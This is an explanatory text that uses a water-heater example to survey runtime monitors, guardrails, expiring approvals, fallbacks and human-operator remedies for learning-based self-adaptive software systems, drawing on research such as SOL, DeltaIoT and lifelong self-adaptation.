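*Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, a July 2026 paper on when people are justified in relying on AI systems, gives formal conditions for such safeguards. A safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and can base its decisions only on what it observes. The heater's shield can block a gain set, but it can't stop someone from opening a second tap and changing the flow.

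### Inputs unlike the training data

Some monitors look for danger indirectly, by checking whether the inputs resemble the data on which the learner trained. When inputs differ strongly from that data, which engineers call being out-of-distribution, the monitor hands control to the fallback. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 136 studies in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, explain that the correct answers are often unavailable while the system runs, so monitors use shifts in the inputs or predictions as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

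Checking each input against its own range is simple but misses unusual combinations. Suppose the heater's learner trained in a town where the inflow averages 8 °C with a standard deviation of 3, and the flow averages 8 litres per minute with a standard deviation of 2. Cold water usually arrives fast there, so the correlation $c$ between temperature and flow is −0.9. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ as the number of standard deviations by which each reading differs from its average, the Mahalanobis distance $d$ measures how unusual the pair is:

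$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2c\,z_1z_2 + z_2^2}{1-c^2}$$

Water at 2 °C arriving at 12 litres per minute has $z_1 = -2$ and $z_2 = 2$, which gives a distance of about 2. Water at 2 °C arriving at 4 litres per minute has a distance of about 9, though neither reading is further from its own average. A monitor with a limit of 4 would keep the learned controller in the first case and hand over control in the second.

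The learner may cope well with unfamiliar inputs, such as slow, cold water. The more serious problem is that familiar inputs can still be unsafe. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct predictions. If limescale builds up on the heating element, the inflow stays the same but each gain set now has a different effect, so a monitor that looks only at the inflow misses the change.

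### Safeguards for learning agents on cloud servers

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) combines several kinds of monitor in one design for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Each Azure server runs small management programs called agents, which do jobs such as creating virtual machines and limiting power use. Wang and colleagues counted 77 agents, none of which learned on the server at the time, and judged that learning could help about 35% of them. SOL is a framework for building agents that learn, and it requires developers to write safeguards along with the learning code.

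SOL divides an agent into two loops that run independently. The model loop collects data, trains the model and makes predictions, and the actuator loop acts on those predictions. Agents have low priority on the server and can lose processor time whenever customers' programs need it. Because the loops are separate, the lightweight actuator loop can still take a safe action when the model loop is stuck.

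One of the test agents, SmartOverclock, uses Q-learning to decide every second whether to run a virtual machine's processor cores faster than their normal frequency. Doing so speeds up some programs but only wastes power on others.

- The data check discards readings outside their possible range before the model can learn from them.
- The model check compares the reward from overclocking with the expected reward at normal frequency. If the average difference over the last ten seconds is too low, SOL replaces the model's predictions with a default, the normal frequency. The model keeps learning in the background, so it can recover.
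- The outcome check ignores the model and measures how much of the time the processor is doing useful work instead of waiting. If the 90th percentile of this share over the last 100 seconds is too low, the agent returns all cores to normal frequency.

Predictions also have an expiry time. If no fresh one arrives within five seconds, the actuator returns to the normal frequency. Operators can call a clean-up function at any time, even if the agent has crashed, to restore the server without knowing how the agent works.

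The outcome check can be slow. If a busy program suddenly goes idle, the 90th percentile doesn't fall until about 90 of the last 100 seconds are idle. Wang and colleagues also check the model because, they say, outcome checks often detect a problem only after it has done some harm.

Another test agent, SmartMemory, learns how often to scan each region of memory so that it can move little-used data to slower storage. It has no correct answers to check its learned scanning rates against, so it scans a random 10% of regions at the highest rate and uses those scans as ground truth. If the learned rates miss more than 25% of the memory accesses in that sample, it switches to a cautious default that moves much less data. The heater could do something similar by running a known gain set on a few setpoint increases each week and comparing the times.

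SmartOverclock improved performance by up to 41% and used 2.25 times less power than overclocking all the time. In one of the failure conditions that Wang and colleagues tested, its power draw rose by 268% without the safeguards and by 18% with them. This is a large improvement, but the designers had anticipated this kind of failure. They also had an easy fallback, because a server at normal frequency still works, only more slowly.

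### Guardrails for operating systems

An operating system may contain several learned components, and their combined effect may cause a problem. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* that SOL ties each safeguard to one agent. A rule such as "no program that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds" concerns the whole system, and any of several learned components could break it. SOL also requires developers to write every check by hand.

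They propose a small language in which developers state a property, when to check it and what to do if it fails. A compiler would turn these statements into monitors inside the core of the operating system. The properties can cover whether a model's inputs resemble its training data, whether its outputs are legal and similar for similar inputs, and how the system behaves. Checks on system behaviour include whether the model beats a simple rule and whether it saves more time than it takes to run. When a property fails, the system can log the event, replace the model with a fallback, retrain it, or stop low-priority programs to free resources. Retraining also needs protection, because a malicious program could keep triggering it.

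The paper's one worked example is LinnOS, a learned component that predicts whether a solid-state drive will respond slowly, so that the system can send the request to another copy of the data. A wrong prediction sends the request to a slow drive. The guardrail checks once a second whether such mistakes exceed 5% and disables the model if they do. Average response times improved after the guardrail disabled the model.

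The printed rule can disable the model but not enable it again. If the drives became predictable again an hour later, the system would still run without the model, and a disabled model makes no predictions that could show it had recovered. SOL avoids this by keeping a distrusted model running without acting on its output. Switching a model back on too readily can also make control go back and forth between the learned behaviour and the fallback. Saxena and colleagues warn of a related problem with several guardrails, where fixing one violation causes another and the system oscillates between them.

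### Approvals that expire

In some newer designs, a language model reviews each adaptation before the executor carries it out. The review lengthens the gap between observation and action. If the managing system works in steps of a quarter of a second and the review takes two seconds, the action arrives eight steps after the observation that prompted it. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often an approval that was correct when given is wrong by the time the system acts on it, as happened with the outdated check in the AWS outage.

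Shraga and colleagues ran five simulated self-adaptive systems. They judged each action the controller proposed twice with a fixed rule, once against the state when it was proposed and once against the state recorded some steps later. For DeltaIoT, the sensor network, the rule was that packet loss must not exceed 10%.

Across all proposals, the verdict on an action had changed after eight steps in 5.3% of cases in one system and 48.4% in another. These figures include changes from unacceptable to acceptable. In DeltaIoT and one other system, the share was near 48% after a single step, so a faster reviewer would help little. In an online marketplace that repairs itself, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so a faster reviewer would help more.

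Correct approvals that expire are the dangerous cases. The table shows their share after eight steps, without and with an expiry rule.

| System | What it adapts | Expired, no rule | Expired, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | sensor network settings | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| SimTune | simulator settings for managing cloud resources | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| mRUBiS | repairs to an online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
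| SWITCH | choice of image-recognition model | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| SimDex | assignment of computing jobs | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The rule estimates how many steps an approval will stay valid. It divides the margin $m$, the distance between the measured value $z$ and its limit, by the recent movement $v$ of that value:

$$\delta = \frac{m}{v}, \qquad v_t = 0.1\,|z_t - z_{t-1}| + 0.9\,v_{t-1}$$

A floor on $v$ and a cap on $\delta$ keep an approval from lasting indefinitely when the value happens to stand still. Suppose packet loss is 0.05, the limit is 0.10 and packet loss has recently been changing by 0.005 a step. The margin of 0.05 lasts ten steps, so an approval that is eight steps old passes. At 0.01 a step, the margin lasts five steps, so the system uses the fallback instead.

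The rule is a heuristic, because recent changes don't limit future ones. In the first case, if packet loss jumps by 0.03 in each of the next two steps, it reaches 0.11 while the approval still has eight steps to run. The rule also ignores direction, so a fast fall in packet loss shortens an approval as much as an equally fast rise.

A rule that rejected every approval would never let an expired one through, so a low expiry rate doesn't prove that a rule is useful. Shraga and colleagues checked the trade-off between blocking expired approvals and keeping reward high only on DeltaIoT, where the mean reward was −960 both with and without the rule. A variant that used only the margin also let no expired approvals through, but its mean reward fell to −1,050. With a fixed deadline, the mean reward was −1,200. Every approval in the test was eight steps old, so a fixed deadline would have accepted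 all of them or none, and the low reward suggests that it rejected them all.

In the main test, the fixed rule supplied the approvals instead of a language model, so all of them were correct at first. In a separate test, four small language models acted as reviewers on DeltaIoT, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later. Those figures combine expired approvals with approvals that were wrong from the start. Nobody has yet tested the expiry rule on a language model's own approvals. The replay method also limits the results, because the recorded later states come from the original runs and don't show how each system would have developed if its actions had arrived late.

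Shraga and colleagues recommend that every approval include the action and situation it covers, the time of the observation, a rule for when the approval expires, and a fallback to use once it has expired. This would also be useful with human reviewers, because they usually take longer than two seconds to respond.

### Missed hazards, false alarms and late action

A monitor that rarely misses a hazard tends to raise many false alarms. Suppose the heater's monitor checks the temperature once a second and raises a false alarm in 1 check out of 100,000. With 86,400 checks a day, it interrupts the heating about six times a week. If the water comes close to overheating once a year, there are about 315 false alarms for each real one. An owner who keeps getting lukewarm showers has a good reason to disconnect the monitor.

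Requiring three high readings in a row would remove nearly all false alarms that come from random noise, but it would add two seconds to the reaction time. In the earlier calculation for full power, this delay lowers the switching limit from 84.5 °C to 81.5 °C, so the monitor would interrupt the heater at temperatures where it now works normally. If the designers kept the limit at 84.5 °C, the monitor could act too late.

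The monitor can also fail together with the controller. Suppose limescale on the thermometer makes it read 10 °C too low. The controller keeps heating because the water seems too cool, and when the water reaches 92 °C, a monitor that uses the same thermometer reads 82 °C and does nothing. A second thermometer helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, points out that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power supplies.

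Even a small share of failures with a common cause removes most of the benefit of independence. If the controller and the monitor each fail once in 1,000 days of use and their failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. If 5% of the controller's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, both fail about once in 20,000 days, roughly 50 times as often.

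### A better driver and a less effective monitor

A measurement of how many hazards a monitor catches can become inaccurate as the learner improves, as Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it as training progressed. An independent monitor used conventional software and a laser scanner that the network did not use to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios.

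The researchers first recorded each drive without the monitor. They then replayed it with the monitor and allowed emergency braking in the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes that it prevented. These are the results in the lightest traffic:

| Version of the driver | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
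| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Without the monitor, version 5 crashed 42% less often than version 2, but when both ran with the monitor, version 5 crashed slightly more often. With twice as many vehicles on the road, version 5 had 26% fewer crashes than version 2 without the monitor and 18% more with it. Averaged over all traffic conditions, version 5 with the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre. A prediction based on version 5's crash rate without the monitor and the monitor's coverage measured on version 2 would have been 0.107.

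An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a driver causes 80 easy hazards, of which the monitor catches 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which it catches 20%. The monitor catches 76 of the 100, and the other 24 become crashes. After more training, the driver causes only 20 easy hazards but 30 hard ones. That is half as many hazards in total, but the monitor catches only 24 of the 50, and the other 26 become crashes. Removing easy hazards lowers the monitor's coverage without causing more crashes. Crashes increase only because the new version causes more hard hazards.

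The monitor still helped every version of the driver, but the experiment guaranteed this by allowing the monitor to prevent crashes but not to cause them. On a real road, sudden braking for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. False alerts occurred in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's time steps. At ten steps per second, that would be one every 10 to 25 seconds if they were evenly spaced. The simulated car was also far more dangerous than any real product, so the figures don't carry over to real cars. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur and don't claim to show how common it is.

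They conclude that engineers must test the learner and the monitor together every time the learner changes. This is a lot of work for a developer who releases a new version each month, and hardly possible for software that learns every day. Some monitors avoid the problem. The heater's switching limit is set for the worst that any controller could do within the reaction time, so it doesn't depend on which controller is running. But a car monitor designed for the worst that everything around the car could do would stop the car all the time.

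### Fallbacks that are unsafe

Everything so far assumes that the fallback is safe. Turning off the heating element prevents scalding and is safe for an hour, but if the monitor leaves it off for weeks, the tank stays lukewarm and *Legionella* bacteria can grow in it. The design therefore also needs a limit on how long the fallback may last.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that no response is safe in every situation. Stopping immediately can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. In software, doing nothing can also be unsafe. Suppose an autoscaler's fallback is to keep the current number of copies of a service. If the monitor triggers the fallback at night with 4 copies running, and the morning traffic needs 20, the service will have an outage. Shraga and colleagues likewise say that their expiry rule, which rejects outdated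 actions, is an improvement only if what the system does instead is acceptable.

The fallback may also have become outdated. Engineers verified the heater's cautious gains for the original element and a certain range of inflow, but by the time the heater needs those gains, it may have a different element and an inflow outside that range. A fallback unused for two years may also contain unnoticed faults. Regular drills, in which the managing system hands over to the fallback under harmless conditions, would reveal some of them. If no prepared fallback fits the situation, the system needs another kind of response, which the next section covers.

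### Fallbacks with and without a proven bound

Some algorithms use a learned prediction and still have a proven limit on how badly they can perform. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys them and describes their guarantees with two numbers. An algorithm is $c$-consistent and $r$-robust if its cost is at most $c$ times the lowest possible cost when the prediction is exact, and at most $r$ times the lowest possible cost for any prediction.

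Their running example is a skier who must decide whether to rent or buy, and cloud services face the same choice. Suppose a managing system can rent an extra server for 1 unit a day or reserve it permanently for 10, and does not know how long it will need the server. If it completely trusts a forecast of short use and keeps renting, its cost can grow without limit. A safer rule by Purohit and colleagues uses a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where a smaller $\lambda$ means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is for 10 days or more, the system reserves the server at the start of day $10\lambda$. Otherwise, it waits until day $10/\lambda$. This rule is $(1+\lambda)$-consistent and $(1+1/\lambda)$-robust.

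With $\lambda = 0.5$, those days are 5 and 20. If the forecast is long but the need ends on day 5, the system pays 4 in rent and 10 for the reservation, a total of 14 instead of 5. If the forecast is short but the need never ends, it pays 19 in rent and then 10 for the reservation, a total of 29 instead of 10. Both totals are below the limit of 3 times the lowest possible cost. The best fixed rule that ignores forecasts guarantees at most twice the lowest possible cost, so the system accepts a worse guarantee in return for lower costs when forecasts are good.

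SOL's safeguards have no such limit. The 18% rise in power was measured under particular faults, and a different fault could cause a larger rise. The LinnOS guardrail and the approval expiry rule have no such limit either. Lacking one may be acceptable when the worst result is wasted electricity, but not when someone's hand is under a tap. The heater's switching limit does have a proof, but the proof depends on accurate values for the heating rate, the reaction time and the stored heat.

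Zhao and colleagues caution that a fallback isn't proven robust just because it resembles an algorithm that is. The proofs also usually leave out the resources needed to make predictions and retrain the model. Two components may each be guaranteed to perform within a factor of 3 of the best possible, but if they share a processor or react to each other's decisions, the whole system has no guarantee until someone proves one for the combination.

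## What can the system do about a failure nobody foresaw?

Engineers gave the water heater a cautious set of gains because they expected overheating, but they can't prepare for every failure this way. An unanticipated failure mode is one for which the designers prepared no specific response. A replaced pipe, an unfamiliar kind of radio interference or two ordinary faults at once can cause one. Researchers disagree about whether software can deal with such failures at all.

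### The dispute over unanticipated change

*Understanding Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems* (Calinescu, Mirandola and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 51 researchers in the field. Fifteen agreed that self-adaptive systems can deal only with anticipated changes, and 36 disagreed. Those who agreed argued that software can't handle a type of change unless someone built it to, and can't even notice a change that nobody thought to monitor. Some of those who disagreed set conditions, such as that the change stays within certain limits or that the system can learn about it, perhaps with human help. Others said only that self-adaptive systems ought to handle unanticipated changes, which isn't evidence that they can. The survey measures the opinions of people who build these systems for research.

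The respondents also disagreed about what it means for a system to be aware of an unexpected change. Five thought noticing unexpected symptoms was enough, while six wanted the system to identify the cause. The difference matters in practice because a system can return to an earlier configuration when it has noticed only a symptom, but retraining a model without some idea of the cause is risky.

In May 2021, researchers at SEAMS, one of the field's main conferences, publicly debated the motion that "handling unanticipated changes is the ultimate challenge for self-adaptation" (SEAMS, *16th Symposium on Software Engineering for Adaptive and Self-Managing Systems 2021*, 2021). Dusparic and Cardozo defended the motion in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021). They argue that designers can't list every possible change, so a system must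 at least be able to represent a new situation as it arises, relate it to earlier ones and work out whether its goals are still achievable. They think learning can do some of this today, but that handling unforeseen situations in general will take several breakthroughs.

The other speakers mostly doubted that this was the right challenge. Shang-Wen Cheng, in *Change Is the Ultimate Self-Adaptive Challenge*, considers anticipated change hard enough. Martina Maggio, a control engineer whose position appears in the programme of SEAMS (2021), wants designers to decide first what range of uncertainty the software should handle. Her example is whether a self-driving car should be prepared for someone jumping in front of it on a freeway, where people are not supposed to be. Once designers have made these decisions, she expects unanticipated changes to become much simpler to handle, leaving the harder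 problems of guarantees, contracts and responsibility for errors. Jeffrey Kephart, who co-wrote the 2003 vision of autonomic computing, ranks unanticipated change second in *Handling Unanticipated Change is the Penultimate Challenge for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021). He thinks the ultimate challenge is finding out what goals people want the system to pursue.

### Anticipation at a higher level

Sceptics can also say that designers who build in a general response to unforeseen failures are still anticipating failures, only in more general terms. The heater could have a rule to go back to the cautious gains if the outflow temperature differs from the model's prediction by more than 3 °C for ten seconds. The rule responds to limescale, a replaced heating element or a new pipe upstream, even if the engineer who wrote it thought of none of them. But the engineer did have to foresee that trouble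 would show in the outflow temperature, that the cautious gains would help, and that ten seconds would be soon enough. If the tank corrodes and metal gets into the water, no reading changes and the rule does nothing.

The sceptics are right about this, but general responses can still be useful. The list of symptoms, available actions and deadlines is much shorter than the list of possible causes, and a single entry can cover causes that nobody imagined. General responses can't handle failures that no sensor detects, that leave too little time to act, or that no available action can correct. Garlan (2021), in *The Unknown Unknowns are not Totally Unknown*, similarly calls the usual division between known and unknown unknowns too crude. For example, the heater's designers know that flow can change, even if they don't know about the new pipe.

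The remedies below are ordered from least to most ambitious, except for calling a person, which comes last because it can accompany any of the others.

### Holding still or going back

The simplest remedy is to stop adapting or to restore the last configuration that worked. The managing system needs a saved copy of that configuration and a record of how well it performed, but it does not need to diagnose the failure.

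Going back to an old configuration works only if it suits present conditions. If the heater switches from set 4 to set 7 and the water starts to overshoot, going back to set 4 helps only if the switch caused the overshoot. If someone halved the flow at the same moment, set 4 may overshoot as well. If the prediction errors began before the switch, something else probably caused them. Restoring something old can also do damage. In the AWS outage, the automation overwrote a newer plan with an old one, which helped take down a database service.

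Deciding which configuration counts as "good" takes time. If the heater requires 20 successful setpoint increases and people raise the setpoint twice a day, a gain set has to run for ten days to qualify, so the most recent good set may date from different weather. The managing system must also block set 7, which it has just abandoned, because its model still predicts that set 7 is best and the planner will otherwise reinstall it in the next cycle. Reverting restores only the configuration. It does not cool the water or recover messages that a network lost.

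In the survey by Calinescu and colleagues, three respondents proposed a default fail-safe action for unanticipated changes, which the survey describes as over-conservative. Nine preferred to adapt existing actions, and four wanted the system to create new ones.

### Giving up some requirements

When no configuration meets every requirement under the new conditions, the system can give up the less important ones in an order that people have set. A hotel might rank keeping water below 90 °C first, supplying hot water at all times second, and reaching the setpoint within 60 seconds third. When limescale makes the 60-second goal unreachable, the heater drops it and keeps the others.

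Doing this is harder for software with formal requirements. Engineers can automatically generate a controller from a specification in GR(1), a restricted logic that divides requirements into assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. The controller must satisfy the guarantees only while the assumptions hold. Once an assumption fails, the specification allows the controller to break any guarantee, including the most important one.

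In the preprint *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) look for ways to weaken such a specification as little as possible. Their example is an arbiter that decides which of two components may use a shared data channel on a chip. It guarantees that each request eventually gets access, that the two components never have access at the same time, and that neither gets access while the channel is locked. Its designers assumed that the channel is always unlocked, written $\Box a$, where $a$ means "unlocked" and $\Box$ means "always". This assumption fails when someone locks the channel during use.

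An earlier repair method dropped the assumption and also the guarantee about locked channels. The resulting arbiter ignores the lock altogether. Georgescu and colleagues point to a weaker assumption that avoids this:

$$\Box\Diamond a$$

This means that, at any moment, the channel will be unlocked again at some later time. The arbiter can then wait for the lock to open, and all the original guarantees still hold. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a component might wait a day for access and the arbiter would still be correct.

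They also mention a repair that assumes the channel is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access. This looks risky on a plain reading of the logic. If the channel stays locked forever while a component is waiting, an arbiter that never grants access breaks its guarantee to that component. But granting access would make the assumption false, and the arbiter would then no longer have to meet its guarantees. A generated controller could therefore satisfy the specification by granting access while the channel is locked, which the designers wanted to forbid.

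Georgescu and colleagues report that their method preserved all the original guarantees in their case studies. When guarantees have to be weakened or deleted, logic can only partly rank the options. One formula is weaker than another if it permits everything the other permits and more. By this measure, weakening a guarantee is better than deleting it. But deleting the guarantee about locks and deleting the one about simultaneous access can't be ranked this way, because each permits behaviour that the other forbids, so people have to decide which guarantee matters more.

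A system that weakens its requirements also needs a way to restore them. If the lock was on for an hour because of maintenance, the original requirements should return afterwards. Otherwise each temporary disturbance lowers the standard permanently, and an attacker who can cause disturbances can remove requirements one after another.

### Reusing an old plan or finding a new one

A system that keeps its requirements needs a plan that meets them in the new situation. The system may have faced a similar situation before. *Antifragility via Online Learning and Monitoring*, a 2025 case study by Scotti, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, builds on this idea. "Antifragile" is the writer Nassim Taleb's word for things that improve through shocks, whereas resilient things only recover from them.

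They used a simulation of DeltaIoT, the sensor network, with 14 sensors and a managing system that learns by trial and error to save energy. It trains in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, so the failed trials do no harm to the network itself. The twin also serves as a detector. At each step $t$, the managing system measures the difference $e_t$ between the network's behaviour and the twin's under the same actions, and keeps a running average:

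$$z_t = 0.1\,e_t + 0.9\,z_{t-1}$$

It reports a change when the average $z_t$ exceeds $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the expected error. If the average starts at zero and the error jumps to $10\sigma$, the alarm comes after four steps, which is one hour in this network. An error of $4\sigma$ takes 14 steps, or three and a half hours. A steady error of $2.9\sigma$ never triggers it.

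After an alarm, the managing system uses cosine similarity to compare the network's state with the average state in each situation it has already learned. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the similarity is at least $2/3$, the system restores the policy stored for that situation. If it is between $1/2$ and $2/3$, the system copies the stored policy and trains the copy further. If it is below $1/2$, the system trains a new policy from scratch and stores it for next time.

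Matching by direction can go wrong because it ignores size. For example, suppose a heater has learned to cope with water that is one standard deviation colder than usual and arrives one standard deviation faster. If the water is then three standard deviations colder and three faster, its similarity to the learned case is exactly 1, so the heater would restore its policy for the milder conditions. A badly matched plan can be worse than none, because the system stops looking for a better one.

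Scotti and colleagues disturbed the network by attaching an extra sensor that flooded it with messages, then removed the sensor and attached it again in a slightly different place. In a separate run, they removed a central sensor and later put it back. On average, the managing system that learned only after an alarm used less energy than one that retrained every four hours and one that trained only once. Retraining on a schedule used more computing without improving results. It also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new.

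However, the manager that human experts designed for DeltaIoT used less energy than any of the learners, even though the learners had trained to reduce energy use. Scotti and colleagues attribute this to the learners' simple linear models. The learners lost fewer packets, though. Starting from a similar policy instead of from scratch did not consistently help, and the detector could miss a change. Energy readings alone would not have revealed the removal of the central sensor or the return of the noisy one; another measurement triggered the alarm. This supports the sceptics' point that someone has to choose what the system monitors.

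When no stored plan fits, the system can search for a new one, as the robot did when it requested a new rule list. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2024) describes a search in which Kinneer and colleagues vary and combine old plans. They found that reusing old plans naively made the result worse. A search also needs a simulator that already reflects the new situation, which is hard to provide when nobody knows what has changed. Scotti and colleagues had to collect at least eight steps (two hours) of new measurements before they could train in the updated twin.

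### Repairing a model against a trusted simulator

The next remedy is to correct the learned model that led to the bad choice. *Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated hospital robot that escorts patients and carries equipment for a doctor. Each mission must succeed with a probability above 0.9. When the managing system predicts a lower probability, it changes settings such as the robot's speed and its distance from people.

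A fast model trained on 500 examples makes these predictions. A slower simulator is more accurate but averages about 16 seconds per configuration, so the robot acts on the fast model's prediction while the simulator checks the decision in the background. If the fast model predicted more than 0.9 and the simulator finds less, the managing system repairs the model in three steps.

1. An explanation method called LIME fits a simple linear formula to the fast model's predictions near the failed configuration. The formula shows which features, such as battery charge or speed, influence the prediction most in that region.
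2. The managing system generates 50 new configurations nearby and varies the influential features the most.
3. The simulator calculates the success probability for each, and the fast model retrains on the old and new examples together.

At 16 seconds each, the 50 simulations take nearly 14 minutes.

The reported average gains of 6.89% and 10.88% are percentage-point increases in the share of adaptation requests that achieve the 0.9 requirement. The smaller gain comes from a simplified test that replaced the simulator with another learned model, trained on 1,000 examples. The larger comes from a test with the real simulator. (The figures printed for the three sampling methods in that test average 10.55, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.) The repairs started from 50 failed adaptations among 100 requests. If those were all the failures, the larger gain raised the success rate from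 50% to about 61%, and about 39% of the adaptations were still ineffective.

The explanation step contributed little. Choosing the 50 examples with its help raised the success rate by 11.33 points, compared with 10.0 points when they were chosen at random near the failure. Most of the benefit came from having trusted examples near the failure. Benecchi and colleagues measured the gains by repeating the same 100 requests, so requests elsewhere might benefit less.

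Three features of the design limit what it can do about unforeseen failures. The check comes after the robot has acted, when a patient may already be waiting alone in a corridor. It also covers only the configuration the planner chose, so it catches options that the fast model overrated but not good options that the model wrongly rejected. Most importantly, Benecchi and colleagues assume that the simulator is right, so the method can correct the learner only by using what the engineers already know. If the hospital lays a slippery new floor and nobody updates the simulator, both models will accept a speed at which the robot skids.

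### Recognising a new kind of situation

Gheibi and Weyns address what they call novel class appearance. Drift can produce a type of result that did not exist during training, so the learner's categories no longer fit. Choosing the original training data more carefully cannot prevent this, because that data contains no examples of the new class.

Their version of DeltaIoT has 16 sensors and 1,296 adaptation options. An operator first divides the possible combinations of packet loss and energy use into ranked classes. Each class is described by a normal distribution and forms an ellipse on a graph of packet loss against energy use. In every cycle, the analyser simulates the options in random order to estimate their packet loss and energy use, looking for one in the best class. If it finds none, it looks for one in the next class.

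Then interference moves most of the options to a part of the graph with no ellipse. The analyser sets aside results that fit no class, but once it has set aside more than ten, it assigns each further result to the closest class. The ranking then means very little, because an option that loses a third of its messages may be placed in the best class only because the other classes are even further away.

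Gheibi and Weyns propose lifelong self-adaptation, which adds a second learning layer above the managing system. Every ten cycles, or 100 minutes, this layer calculates the share of recent results that lie more than three standard deviations from every known class. If a class is normally distributed in two dimensions, only about 1% of its members lie that far out. If the share reaches 20%, the layer infers that new classes have appeared, estimates how many there are, and fits an ellipse to each. It shows the classes on a graph to an operator, who can redraw the new ones and then ranks old and new together. The managing system then uses the updated ranking.

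In the main test, the new classes appeared at cycle 250. Before that, packet loss was about 10% with every method. The table shows the averages over the following 101 cycles. Utility combines the two goals, weighting packet loss at 0.8 and energy at 0.2, and higher is better.

| Method | Packet loss | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer without operator feedback | 38.04% | 0.58 |
| Existing method that predicts and filters options | 37.32% | 0.59 |
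| Second layer with operator feedback | 17.96% | 0.80 |
| Ideal classes, worked out afterwards | 17.65% | 0.81 |

The interference accounts for about 7 percentage points of the extra packet loss, since packet loss did not fall below 17.65% even with the ideal classes. Outdated classes added another 20 points, nearly all of which the second layer removed when it had feedback. Without feedback, the second layer made no difference, because classes that nobody has ranked do not affect which option the system chooses.

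The benefit of feedback depended on the situation. Gheibi and Weyns varied the order in which the groups of classes appeared and whether packet loss or energy mattered more. Utility averaged 0.79 with feedback and 0.68 without. In three of the six orders, feedback did not clearly improve utility because all the methods already did well. All the tests used one simulated network, and a program stood in for the operator and ranked the classes by a fixed preference. The program never hesitated or made a mistake, so the results apply to an ideal operator.

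The new classes were only partly unforeseen. Nobody told the software where they would appear, but engineers had chosen packet loss and energy as the two quantities to plot, and had assumed that any new class would be roughly elliptical and that the old boundaries would not move. A failure that corrupts the content of messages but still delivers all of them would not show up on this graph.

Retraining can make a failure worse when the measurements are wrong. When the limescale-covered thermometer reads 10 °C too low, every prediction looks 10 °C too high. A drift detector reports a change, the model retrains on the false readings, and it learns that each gain set heats the water less than before. The planner then picks stronger gains. Comparing the readings with those of a second thermometer before retraining could catch the error.

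### Calling a person

Mahdavi Hezavehi distinguishes a human in the loop, who carries out part of the managing system's work, from a human on the loop, who watches and acts only when needed. The operator in lifelong self-adaptation is in the loop, because the new classes have no effect until someone ranks them. Of the remedies, involving an operator depends least on the designers' foresight, since a person can notice a problem they didn't anticipate, such as water that tastes of metal.

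Asking a person works only if someone is available, has enough information to judge and can answer in time. DeltaIoT adapts every ten minutes, so a prompt operator might delay it by one or two cycles. The heater can become dangerous in two seconds, so it has to hold, go back or shut down first and call someone afterwards. Answering may also take work. Lifelong self-adaptation was applied earlier to a station that mixes and delivers gases, where people had to run chemical tests to label some of the samples by gas. The learner therefore requested labels only for the samples expected to help it most.

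Calling an operator can also do harm, because someone who sees an unfamiliar graph at three in the morning may rank the new classes wrongly, and the managing system will then consistently pursue the wrong option. Dusparic and Cardozo end by discussing whether people should build systems that set their own behaviour and goals without a human supervisor, even if it becomes possible. In the experiment by Gheibi and Weyns, the software could find the new classes but had no basis for preferring one to another, which is a practical reason to keep a supervisor.

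### Testing a remedy for the unforeseen

Engineers can't write a test for a failure they haven't thought of, so they inject known faults and watch what happens. This is called chaos engineering, and it is sometimes done in live systems. The flooding and missing sensors in the study by Scotti and colleagues are faults of this kind. Such tests show whether the detector picks up a fault, how long it takes, what the remedy does, and whether the system returns to normal when the fault ends.

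Fault-injection tests can't show how the system would handle unforeseen failures in general, because someone has to think of each fault to inject. If a remedy copes with 30 out of 30 independently chosen faults, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 10% of the faults they might have chosen. That confidence doesn't extend to faults they would never have chosen. The problem is worse when the people who design the remedy also pick the faults, because they tend to pick ones that show up in the measurements they already watch.

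Some tests come closer to real surprise. One team can build the remedy while another chooses the faults and keeps them secret. Developers can also withhold whole kinds of situations from training, as Gheibi and Weyns did when they trained on some groups of classes and introduced the others later. Testers can also take faults from old incident reports, which describe failures that did surprise somebody, although the designers may have read them.

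To show that a system learns from failure, testers should inject the same fault twice into two copies of it, only one of which may learn in between. If the learning copy recovers faster the second time and the other doesn't, the learning helped. Scotti and colleagues brought back their noisy sensor, but they compared performance averaged over whole runs, which doesn't isolate the second encounter.

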